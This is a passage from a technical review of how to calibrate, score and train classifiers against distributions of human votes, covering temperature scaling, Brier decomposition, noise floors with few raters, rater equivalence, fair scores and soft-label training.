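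Baan and colleagues used these measures to examine temperature scaling, the standard remedy for poor calibration. After training, a developer chooses a single softmax temperature for all items, usually the one that gives the best log score on held-out labels. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the categories, so accuracy stays the same. Baan and colleagues gave the method an advantage by choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items, a temperature of 2.0.

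| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mean size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |

Temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) by more than three quarters, but it cut the average distance between the predictions and the votes by only 15%. It left fewer predictions badly wrong but also fewer almost exactly right. The average entropy difference between the model and the raters went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from being more certain than the raters to less certain.

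To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues also drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the share for each label as a prediction. These predictions had far smaller errors than those of either version of RoBERTa. Their measured errors are slightly too small, because the 20 votes are among the 100 used for scoring.

### Temperature scaling on majority labels

Temperature scaling can even make a model worse at predicting votes. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using artificial data made up of three clusters of points on a plane. Everyone gives the left cluster one label and the right cluster another. In the middle cluster, 70% of raters would choose a third label and 30% the right cluster's label, so the majority label there is always the third one. The researchers trained a small neural network on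 majority labels, then fitted a temperature to the majority labels of held-out points.

They calculated ECE against the majority labels and also against votes sampled from the true shares, averaged over 100 draws. Temperature scaling lowered the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against sampled votes from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and a temperature below 1 makes a model more confident. If the clusters are equally large, a model that is certain about every point would be 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the points, for an error of 10%. Scaling had brought the network close to that level of overconfidence. Two other common corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, did no better, with errors of 9.70% and 9.65% against sampled votes.

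The running example shows why this happens. Tripling the raw scores behind the 62/25/13 prediction gave 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, and a temperature of 3 would restore the original prediction. If a developer scores the model against the vote shares, the log score is best at exactly that temperature, but against the label "entailment" it keeps improving as the temperature falls. Each contested item whose majority label the model gets right therefore lowers the fitted temperature, and only items it gets wrong can raise it. Models usually make enough mistakes on real datasets to keep the temperature above 1, but it still ends up too low. For one CIFAR-10H classifier, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares.

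The miscalibration is greatest where people disagree most. On CIFAR-10H, the gap between the scaled model's confidence and the share of raters who chose its top answer was about 2 percentage points on nearly unanimous images and about 18 on the most contested ones.

Tao and colleagues repair the method by changing the labels used to fit the temperature. They use the vote shares or, if these are not available, one randomly chosen vote per item. One vote is enough because the log score is strictly proper and the temperature is the only number to estimate. Over a thousand or more items, the random error from sampling votes averages out. The table gives the ECE against sampled votes, in per cent, on four benchmarks with two models each.

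| Dataset and model | No scaling | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to vote shares | Fitted to one vote per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
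| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.6 | 24.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In all eight cases, scaling on majority labels was better than no scaling, so the harm in the artificial example did not recur, although the method corrected too little.

The votes for the skin-lesion images in ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST are synthetic. For ISIC 2019, the researchers built a table of how often dermatologists would give each diagnosis for a given consensus diagnosis, and drew nine votes per image from it. The votes for every melanoma therefore come from the same distribution, however typical or odd the melanoma looks. These results cannot show whether the repair works when some images are harder than others with the same diagnosis.

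Tao and colleagues also tested Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible correction that learns a whole matrix of adjustments to the raw scores. When they fitted it to majority labels, it did worse than a single temperature in seven of the eight cases, but fitting it to vote shares reduced the error by 55 to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. They also tried a version of temperature scaling that needs no individual votes and instead softens every majority label by the same amount, based on the model's average uncertainty. This reduced the error by 9 to 77%. The smallest gain was on ISIC 2019 with ViT-S/16, whose uncertainty was a poor predictor of the spread of votes.

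Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much fitting to hard labels instead of vote shares increases the squared distance between predictions and votes. The study used three sizes of image classifier on CIFAR-10H and three sizes of language model on each of the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. Dogah fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to vote shares on half of the test items, then compared them on the other half. The temperature fitted to hard labels gave a larger distance in all nine cases, by only 0.002 to 0.003 on images but by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs. Isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a rising step function, produced the same pattern.

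The vote shares were expected to do better, since the score measures distance from votes and the fitting items came from the same test set. The size of the gap is more informative, although part of it may arise because the hard labels came from a separate validation set rather than from the contested pairs. Dogah also found that the gap grew with model size on the SNLI pairs, from 0.045 to 0.053, but shrank with size on the MNLI pairs. Dogah treats the MNLI result as inconclusive because those models were only 50 to 53% accurate. But the largest model on the SNLI pairs was also only 53% accurate, so there is little evidence either way about the effect of size.

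Even the right temperature removes only part of the error. On Dogah's sentence pairs, switching from hard labels to vote shares reduced the squared distance by between a sixth and just under a half. In Tao and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, the same switch reduced ECE by 69% but improved the average log score only from 0.886 to 0.862. Roughly 0.65 of each log score is the entropy of the votes, given ChaosNLI's mean normalised entropy of 0.59. The remainder is the KL divergence, which fell by only about a tenth.

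### Calibrated on average, but unable to tell items apart

ECE can improve so much more than the log score because calibration concerns averages over groups. Suppose there are 100 chatbot replies. For 50 of them, 10% of readers would judge the reply unsafe, and for the other 50, half would. A model that predicts 30% for every reply is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of all the judgements are "unsafe", but its predictions don't distinguish between the two groups of replies.

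The Brier score reveals this failure when split into three parts, a method that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) attributes to Murphy in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Group the items by prediction, and let *w_k* be the share of judgements in the group with prediction *p_k*, *q_k* the observed share of "unsafe" in that group, and *m* the overall share. By the same algebra as for a single item, the mean squared error in a group is

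(*p_k* − *q_k*)² + *q_k*(1 − *q_k*).

The average of *q_k*(1 − *q_k*) over groups equals *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of the *q_k*, which gives

Brier score = Σ *w_k*(*p_k* − *q_k*)² − Σ *w_k*(*q_k* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is called reliability, although it measures calibration error and so should be low. The second, resolution, measures how far the observed shares differ between groups and should be high. The last, uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall share. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to other strictly proper scores and to more than two categories.

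The table compares three models on the 100 replies. The Brier score in the table includes only the squared error for "unsafe", which is half the sum over both categories. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed shares.

| Model's predictions for the two halves | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
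| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 and 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0325 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.2025 |

The model that predicts 0.15 and 0.75 is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score than the one that always predicts 0.30. It is also more useful to a company that withholds replies above a threshold of 0.2. The company would make the right decision on every reply with this model, but would withhold all 100 with the constant one. A developer could also correct the model's predictions, which are too high, by changing 0.15 to 0.10 and 0.75 to 0.50, but no such correction can help the constant model. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the loss from giving the same probability to items with different outcomes "refinement loss".

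Kohli applied this split to ChaosNLI, with vote shares in place of single outcomes. The uncertainty term then measures how much vote shares vary between items. It was 0.247, which is also the resolution a perfect model would have. A classifier trained on majority labels had a reliability of 0.033 and a resolution of 0.160. Label smoothing, which shifts the same small amount of probability from the majority label to the others on every training item, improved reliability to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, at 0.161. Training on vote shares improved both, to 0.005 and 0.171. Even then, about 0.076 of the remaining 0.081 squared distance came from the model's failure to distinguish between items, which better calibration cannot fix.

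### Entropy correlation

Resolution does not directly measure whether a model can identify contested items, because a model also gains resolution by telling clear entailments from clear contradictions, and people agree on both. Kohli equates resolution with the ability to identify contested items and expects a model with the same uncertainty on every item to have a resolution near zero, but the smoothed model's resolution of 0.161 contradicts this.

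Entropy correlation tests only whether a model is uncertain where people disagree. A researcher calculates the entropy of the prediction and of the votes for each item, then correlates the two across items. The result is close to 1 if the model's uncertainty rises and falls with people's disagreement, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. An organisation that can send only some items to a human reviewer, or collect extra votes on only some, needs items ranked by likely disagreement more than it needs exact percentages.

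Kohli found an entropy correlation of 0.487 for the classifier trained on majority labels and 0.643 for the one trained on vote shares. Temperature scaling raised the first figure only to 0.491, because it applies the same temperature to every prediction and so hardly changes which items have the most uncertain predictions.

Entropy does not depend on which category has which share, so a model that predicts 13/25/62 when people split 62/25/13 has exactly the right entropy, although 49 of every 100 votes would have to change for the two distributions to match. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) compared GPT-3.5's judgements of offensive texts with people's and found a few texts where the entropies matched but the distributions were far apart.

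A correlation also ignores the overall level of uncertainty. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) correlates the variances of yes/no ratings, *p*(1 − *p*), instead of their entropies. Suppose that 10%, 30% and 50% of people would call three comments offensive, and a model predicts 5%, 12% and 15%. The variance correlation is almost exactly 1, even though the model predicts only 15% for the comment that divides people evenly. The study therefore also reports a distance between the distributions.

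Models trained on single labels are generally poor at identifying the items people disagree about. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers for CIFAR-10H and for FER+, a set of face photographs each labelled for emotion by up to ten people. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the entropy of people's votes ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Disagreement among the eight models was only a modestly better indicator.

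Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on the finding that all eight models chose the same category, while the human raters disagreed, on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images. These percentages exaggerate the problem, because a single dissenting vote makes an image count as divided. With 51 raters who each err 1% of the time, about 40% of unambiguous images would have at least one stray vote. The correlations are better evidence, since one stray vote adds little entropy.

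*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech and found that it was nearly as confident on comments that divided the raters as on comments they agreed on. Each comment had at most five votes, so some that looked unanimous would probably have divided a larger group, and the true difference in confidence may be somewhat bigger.

Khurana and colleagues responded by training a second model to estimate the crowd's distribution of votes. The classifier abstains unless its own distribution is close to that estimate. Using distance alone, it would still answer items on which it and the crowd are both evenly split, so they also tried adding the classifier's entropy to the distance. On NLI, where they could train the second model on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, the method beat existing ways of deciding when to abstain. On hate speech, where they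 had to build the crowd estimate from models of individual raters, it was only competitive with them.

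## Scoring against a handful of raters

Most test sets have three to five votes per item, so even a model that predicts the true shares will rarely match the observed ones. Its score therefore depends partly on how many people rated each item.

### The noise floor

Suppose a model predicts the true shares *q* exactly, and *n* randomly chosen people vote independently on the item. The observed share *hᵢ* of votes for category *i* then has a variance of *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)/*n*. Adding up the categories gives the model's expected squared distance from the votes:

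mean Σ (*hᵢ* − *qᵢ*)² = (1 − Σ *qᵢ*²)/*n*.

This is the noise floor, the score that a perfect model would still get. In the 62/25/13 example, 1 − Σ *qᵢ*² is 0.536, so the floor is 0.107 with five raters and 0.005 with 100. A model that predicts some other distribution *p* has the same noise added to its real error:

mean Σ (*hᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² + (1 − Σ *qᵢ*²)/*n*.

KL divergence has a similar floor. When the observed shares are close to the true ones, KL(*h* ‖ *q*) is approximately ½ Σ (*hᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²/*qᵢ*. Replacing each squared difference with its expected value, the variance of *hᵢ*, gives ½ Σ (1 − *qᵢ*)/*n*, which for *K* categories is (*K* − 1)/(2*n*). The table compares this approximation with the exact values for the example and also shows the expected squared distance for the confident forecast of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

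| Raters | Squared distance, perfect model | Squared distance, confident model | KL, perfect model | (*K* − 1)/(2*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.179 | 0.298 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.227 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.027 | 0.146 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A perfect model tested with three raters (0.179) scores worse than the confident model tested with 100 (0.125). Raw scores from datasets with different numbers of raters are therefore not comparable, and neither are averages across such datasets. For example, *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make its ratings match people's, and averaged the results over 14 test sets with between 3 and 100 raters per item. The Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.198 on ChaosNLI, which has 100 raters per item, and 0.546 on a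 set of code comparisons with three. On the 62/25/13 item, a perfect model would average a distance of about 0.04 with 100 raters and 0.32 with three. Much of the gap could therefore be sampling noise, although the two test sets also differ in difficulty and number of categories.

Comparing models on the same votes is safer, because under squared distance and KL the noise adds the same amount to every model's expected score. But the noise makes improvements look smaller in percentage terms. Halving the confident model's true squared distance would reduce the distance measured with five raters by only about a quarter, from 0.227 to 0.167.

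### Subtracting the noise

The true shares are unknown, so a researcher has to estimate the floor from the votes. Putting the observed shares into (1 − Σ *qᵢ*²)/*n* gives too low a figure, because a small sample tends to look more unanimous than the population. On average, 1 − Σ *hᵢ*² is only (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true value. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects for this, as it does for an ordinary sample variance:

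corrected squared distance = Σ (*hᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² − (1 − Σ *hᵢ*²)/(*n* − 1).

*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance to the true distribution. The amount subtracted is the share of rater pairs who disagree, divided by *n*. If five raters split 3/1/1, seven of the ten pairs disagree, so the amount subtracted is 0.7/5 = 0.14.

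For a model that predicts 62/25/13, the raw squared distance from those five votes is 0.008, and the corrected distance is −0.132. Negative values are normal on single items. If all five raters had chosen entailment, the correction would be zero and the distance 0.224. For a perfect model, the positive and negative values average to zero, so the corrected distance is useful only as an average over many items. Rounding negative values up to zero would bring the bias back.

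Mimori and colleagues simulated a perfect predictor on yes/no items whose true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1. By the noise-floor formula, its raw squared distance should average 0.167 with two votes per item and 0.067 with five. The corrected estimates were close to the true value of zero in both cases. The correction needs at least two votes per item, because a single vote gives no information about how much raters disagree. For ordinal ratings, the same correction works at each cut point, so a researcher can subtract Σ *H_k*(1 − *H_k*)/(*n* − 1) from the squared cumulative distance.

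The correction assumes that each item's raters are an independent random sample of the population. If the same four people rate every item, as in Par, and happen to be stricter than most, the error affects every item in the same direction, and adding items will not average it out.

Calibration measures have a noise floor too, but it depends mainly on the number of items in each bin. A bin with ten items can look miscalibrated by chance even if the model is perfect. To correct for this, Mimori and colleagues take the squared gap in each bin and subtract the variance of the items' vote shares divided by one less than the number of items. This correction works even with one vote per item.

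KL has no equally simple correction. Its floor is the true entropy minus the average entropy of the votes, so an exact correction would need an unbiased estimate of the true entropy, and none exists. The average of any quantity calculated from *n* votes is a polynomial in the true shares, of degree at most *n*. The sum of squared shares is a polynomial of degree two, so two votes are enough to estimate it, but entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial. The entropy of the votes is too low on average. With five raters, it averages 0.67 nats for the 62/25/13 item, while the true entropy is 0.91.

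Subtracting (*K* − 1)/(2*n*) works reasonably well when every category gets several votes, but badly when people nearly agree. If 98% of people choose one label and 1% choose each of the other two, the real floor with five raters is 0.06, but the formula gives 0.20. Reporting the difference in KL between two models on the same votes is better, because the entropy of the votes cancels, leaving an unbiased estimate of the difference between the models' true KL divergences.

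### Comparing models with people

A model's score is easier to interpret next to the score a person would get on the same task. The usual method is to hold out one rater, treat that rater's vote as a prediction, and compare it with the distribution of the other votes. Including the rater's own vote in that distribution would understate human error. On the 62/25/13 item with five raters, the expected squared distance between a rater's vote and the distribution is 0.67 when it covers the other four raters, but only 0.43 when it covers all five.

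A single vote is a poor forecast of a distribution, so it is an easy baseline for a model to beat. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, instead compare a classifier with panels of different sizes. They combine some of the votes on each item into the panel's prediction, then score both the panel and the classifier against the remaining votes. The classifier's rater equivalence, which they originally called "survey equivalence", is the size of the smallest panel that scores at least as well as the classifier. A value of 1.96 means a panel with two raters on 96% of items and one rater on the rest.

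Resnick and colleagues score a classifier against one rater at a time and average the results, because scoring against a majority vote exaggerates how often the classifier agrees with people. Suppose that 60% of people would call a comment abusive and a classifier always answers "abusive". It agrees with 60% of people, but it would match the majority of three raters 65% of the time and the majority of a very large panel almost always. If the question has a true answer and only that answer matters, they recommend obtaining it, for instance from a biopsy, because scoring against a panel of any size is not guaranteed to rank two classifiers correctly.

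Rater equivalence depends heavily on how the researcher turns the panel's votes into a prediction. In the running example, the raw vote shares of *m* raters have an expected squared distance of 0.536/*m* from the true distribution. The uniform forecast has a squared distance of 0.130, so by this measure it is equivalent to about four raters, even though it contains no information about the item. Raw shares are a weak benchmark because a panel of one always predicts 100% for a single answer.

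Resnick and colleagues therefore use the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, which learns from the other items which vote usually follows a given set of votes. If 90% of other items with two votes for "abusive" and one against got "abusive" as their next vote, it predicts "abusive" with 90% probability. They prove that, with enough items, no other way of combining the votes gives panels a better expected score under any proper scoring rule. The combiner therefore gives the lowest, and so the most demanding, rater equivalence.

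They applied the method with the log score to three older systems. A classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.24 raters before calibration and 7.63 after. The confidence intervals were wide because adding raters to a panel of that size barely improves its score, so a small change in the classifier's score greatly changes the equivalent number of raters. A classifier that estimated the credibility of news events from tweets was equivalent to only 0.48 raters, which is as informative as asking one person about 48% of the events and guessing the average for the rest.

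The third system was Reddit's vote count, used to predict which of two images people would prefer. It was worth 2.39 raters, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. The figure would have been 11.41 if the benchmark had combined the raters' judgements as raw vote shares, so a rater equivalence means little without a description of the combiner.

Even with a good combiner, the number of raters a model is worth depends on the task. When people nearly always agree, one rater predicts the others well, so a strong model may be worth only one or two raters. A mediocre model can be worth several when people are divided, because a single vote then predicts the others poorly. The measure is therefore more useful for choosing between a classifier and a panel on one task than for comparing models across datasets.

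Models and people must also be scored against the same reference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mismatch can reverse a conclusion. It compares five language models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For judgements of whether an answer did what the task required, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and one person, and 0.474 between two people. The models' correlation rose to 0.519 when they were compared with the mean of all three raters, which made them appear better than the human level of 0.474.

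That rise occurs because averaging raters reduces sampling noise. If raters have equal variance and correlate with each other at *r*, replacing one rater with the mean of *m* raters multiplies a model's correlation by √(*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)). With three raters and *r* = 0.474, this turns 0.418 into 0.519, the reported figure. Mukherjee and colleagues correct the comparison by holding out one rater and scoring both that rater and the models against the mean of the other two. Their results, which they give as angles, correspond to correlations of about 0.55 for people and 0.49 for models, so the models are again below the human level, though the best of the five slightly exceeded it.

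### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget, a researcher can have many items rated by a few people each or fewer items rated by many. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted vote distributions to real datasets and used them to simulate human votes and the answers of two models. One model answered from the same distribution as people, and the other from a distribution containing 30% noise in the main results. They looked for the smallest number of human votes that would reveal the difference between the models at the usual 5% significance level, trying between 1 and 500 raters per item.

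| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority | Manhattan distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 votes, 1 per item | 1,000 votes, 120 per item | 1,000 votes, 200 per item |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 votes, 1 per item | 500 votes, 80 per item | 1,000 votes, 300 per item |
| D3code (offensive text, 21 countries) | 2,500 votes, 2 per item | 1,000 votes, 140 per item | 1,000 votes, 100 per item |
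| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 votes, 1 per item | 250 votes, 40 per item | 250 votes, 1 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 votes, 100 per item | 250 votes, 240 per item | 500 votes, 500 per item |

Accuracy usually worked best with one or two raters per item, while the distances mostly worked best with dozens or hundreds. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 votes can be enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting up to 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items.

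These figures are poor targets for a real test set. At 80 votes per item, 500 votes cover about six conversations, and at 240 per item, 250 votes cover a single tweet. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model has the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models fail on some kinds of item and not on others, and six conversations would probably miss this. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so adding raters reduced the noise in the models' distributions as well. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate models that output probabilities directly. Their confidence intervals for Manhattan distance favour fewer raters per item, since they were narrowest with between one and eight.

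*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion by resampling real ratings. It found that, for the same total number of ratings, rating each document once ranked systems more stably than rating half as many documents twice. It compared only one and two ratings per document.

A short calculation explains why the advice differs. Suppose a score is an average over single votes, with a variance between items of *a* and a variance between votes on the same item of *b*. With *N* items and *K* votes on each, the variance of the average is

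*a*/*N* + *b*/(*NK*).

If the total number of votes is fixed, so is the second term, and the first is smallest when there are as many items as possible, so one vote per item is best. This applies to the difference between two models' Brier or log scores, which is an average over votes, but not to the Manhattan distance, which can also favour the wrong forecast when there are few raters. The choice of distance may therefore explain some of the apparent need for 100 raters.

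If preparing a new item costs as much as *c* votes, the best number of raters per item becomes √(*cb*/*a*). For example, if *c* = 4 and votes on one item vary nine times as much as items do (*b*/*a* = 9), the best number is six. More raters are also needed to learn about individual items, such as which ones divide people, and the corrected squared distance requires at least two raters per item.

All these calculations are too optimistic if the same people rate many items, because each person's habits then affect many votes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included this effect in simulations and found that researchers would need larger budgets. Under one error measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on toxic comments.

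### When the model's distribution is also a sample

A researcher who can't read probabilities directly from a language model may ask it the same question several times and count the answers. These counts are a noisy sample of the model's distribution. If the model gives *m* independent answers and its distribution is *p*, sampling adds (1 − Σ *pᵢ*²)/*m* to the expected squared distance. With five answers and five raters, as in the triage benchmark AcuityBench, a perfect model of the 62/25/13 item would have an expected squared distance of 0.214.

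Sampling a model's answers adds error that, unlike the noise from human votes, differs between models and favours overconfident ones. Suppose that 10% of people would call a reply unsafe, and that a researcher estimates each model's prediction from five sampled answers. A model that answers "unsafe" 10% of the time has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9/5 = 0.018 against the true share. A model that never answers "unsafe" has an error of 0.1² = 0.010, so it scores better.

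Weather forecasters have the same problem, because they run a simulation several times from slightly different starting points and count how many runs produce rain. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, analyses scores that are "fair", meaning that they reward sets of forecasts that behave as if they came from the same distribution as the outcome. For the squared distance, the fair version subtracts the model's sampling noise in the same way as the raters'. If *g* stands for the shares among the model's *m* answers, the distance corrected for both is

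Σ (*hᵢ* − *gᵢ*)² − (1 − Σ *hᵢ*²)/(*n* − 1) − (1 − Σ *gᵢ*²)/(*m* − 1).

In the 10% example, the honest model's expected error would then be zero and the other model's would still be 0.010. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) notes that fair scores also make it possible to compare systems that produce different numbers of forecasts.

The log score is harder to correct. If a model gives contradiction a probability of 13%, about half of all samples of five answers will not include it, and a single human vote for contradiction then makes the score infinite. According to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), the uncorrected log score favours forecasts that are too spread out, while the continuous form of the ranked probability score favours forecasts that are too narrow. The fair version of the log score also works for fewer kinds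 of distribution.

Fair scores require the model's answers to be independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the usual adjustment stops being fair when the answers depend on each other. Separate calls to a language model give independent answers, but five ratings written in one reply generally are not independent, because each can depend on the ones before it.

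Another risk of training on a fair score is that it can fail to penalise a single stray answer. If a rater gives 5 out of 5 and four of a model's five answers are also 5, the fair ranked probability score is zero whether the remaining answer is 4 or 1. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes the same weakness in weather models and how to remedy it by mixing in a little of the uncorrected score.

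Whether to correct the score depends on how the model will be used. *Ensemble forecasts*, the documentation for the software package scoringrules, treats the drawn sample as the forecast by default, because decision-makers usually have only that sample. A company that will always act on five answers should score those five without correction, while a researcher measuring how well the model's underlying distribution matches people's should use the fair version of the score.

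Drawing more answers is often the easiest solution, since 100 would reduce the added noise in the running example to 0.005. But this doesn't make the model more accurate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) points out that a survey researcher who generates too many synthetic answers can get a narrow confidence interval around the model's average that misses the human average. The paper's method uses human data to choose how many answers to generate. For yes/no questions, the paper interprets a closely related number as the size of the human sample that the model is worth.

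## Training classifiers on the votes

A developer with several votes per item can use them to train a model as well as test it. The usual method, soft-label training, keeps the network and loss of ordinary training but replaces the majority label with the vote shares. In experiments on text and images, this has consistently brought predictions closer to people's votes but has improved accuracy only a little or not at all.

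### The loss and its gradient

The standard training loss is the cross-entropy between a target *h* and the prediction *p*,

−Σ *hⱼ* ln *pⱼ*.

A hard label sets one *hⱼ* to 1 and the others to 0, while soft-label training uses the observed shares. Softmax makes ln *pⱼ* equal to *sⱼ* − ln Σ exp(*sₖ*), where the *s* are the network's raw scores. Because the shares sum to one, the loss becomes

ln Σ exp(*sₖ*) − Σ *hⱼsⱼ*,

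and its gradient, the slope with respect to each score, is

*pⱼ* − *hⱼ*,

the predicted share minus the observed share. Training lowers a score when this difference is positive and raises it when the difference is negative, so the pressure disappears only when the prediction matches the votes.

Suppose the model predicts 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for the 62/25/13 item. The slopes are 0.28, −0.17 and −0.11, so training lowers the score for entailment and raises the other two. With the hard label "entailment", the slopes would be −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, so training would make the overconfident model even more confident.

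A developer can also train on one vote at a time. Whenever an item comes up, the program draws one of its votes at random and treats it as a hard label. In the example, 62% of draws give slopes of −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, 25% give 0.90, −0.92 and 0.02, and 13% give 0.90, 0.08 and −0.98. Averaged over the draws, the slopes are 0.28, −0.17 and −0.11, the same as in soft-label training. *Same Target, Different Basins* proves the general case by showing that the average of −ln *pᵢ* over the votes is −Σ *hᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, the soft-label loss.

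The two methods therefore have the same expected objective and differ only in the noise that random drawing adds. The mean squared size of that noise is 1 − Σ *hⱼ*², which is 0.536 for the example and zero for a unanimous item. The argument holds even for a dataset with one vote per item, if that vote comes from a random rater. It does not hold for majority labels, because the majority label for the example item is always "entailment".

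*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) trains several models on drawn votes and then learns how to combine them. On four small LeWiDi datasets, this reduced cross-entropy by 40 to 78% compared with other methods, including soft-label training. Much of that gain may come from combining up to ten models.

To compensate for rare categories, Cui and colleagues multiply each category's term in the loss by a weight *αⱼ* that is larger for rarer categories. This common adjustment distorts the predicted distribution of votes, although they state that it does not. The weighted loss is lowest when the predicted share *pⱼ* is proportional to *αⱼhⱼ* rather than to the actual vote share *hⱼ*. In their hate speech data, the common category outnumbers the rare one by about ten to one, so if 10% of raters see hate speech in a comment, the weighted loss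 is lowest at a prediction of about 52%. The effect on their system is limited because this loss only sets how much each finished model contributes. A developer who trained a whole network this way would get a model that greatly overestimates the vote shares of rare categories.

### Early results on images

In an early demonstration with CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues trained eight neural network designs, each on 9,000 of the 10,000 images at a time, with either the vote shares or the dataset's ordinary hard labels. They tested the networks on the 50,000 images that normally serve as CIFAR-10's training set, and on less familiar pictures from other sources. In the least familiar set, "deer" included ibex and gazelles, and "horse" included zebras.

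All these test images had ordinary hard labels, so the test had no built-in bias towards soft-label training. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar ones. Accuracy rose for every network on every test set. Cross-entropy improved more, falling from about 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 images and from about 2.9 to 1.8 on the least familiar ones. The networks trained on votes were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

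Cross-entropy can fall even if a network has not learned which images are ambiguous, because networks trained on hard labels tend to be overconfident and almost anything that makes them more cautious will help. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) changed the labels of 900 CIFAR-10 training images and left about 6,100 with hard labels. Cross-entropy against held-out votes was 2.03 when the 900 also had hard labels, 1.33 when they had vote shares, and 1.60 when they had equal probabilities for all ten categories. The equal probabilities therefore produced about 60% of the improvement that vote shares did.

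Even those uniform labels carried some information about which images were contested, because Collins and colleagues had chosen most of the 900 images because people disagreed about them. Label smoothing is a cleaner test because it treats all items alike.

### Why label smoothing cannot find contested items

Label smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability, *α*, from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all *K* categories. If *y* is the majority label, the target for category *j* is

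(1 − *α*) × 1[*j* = *y*] + *α*/*K*.

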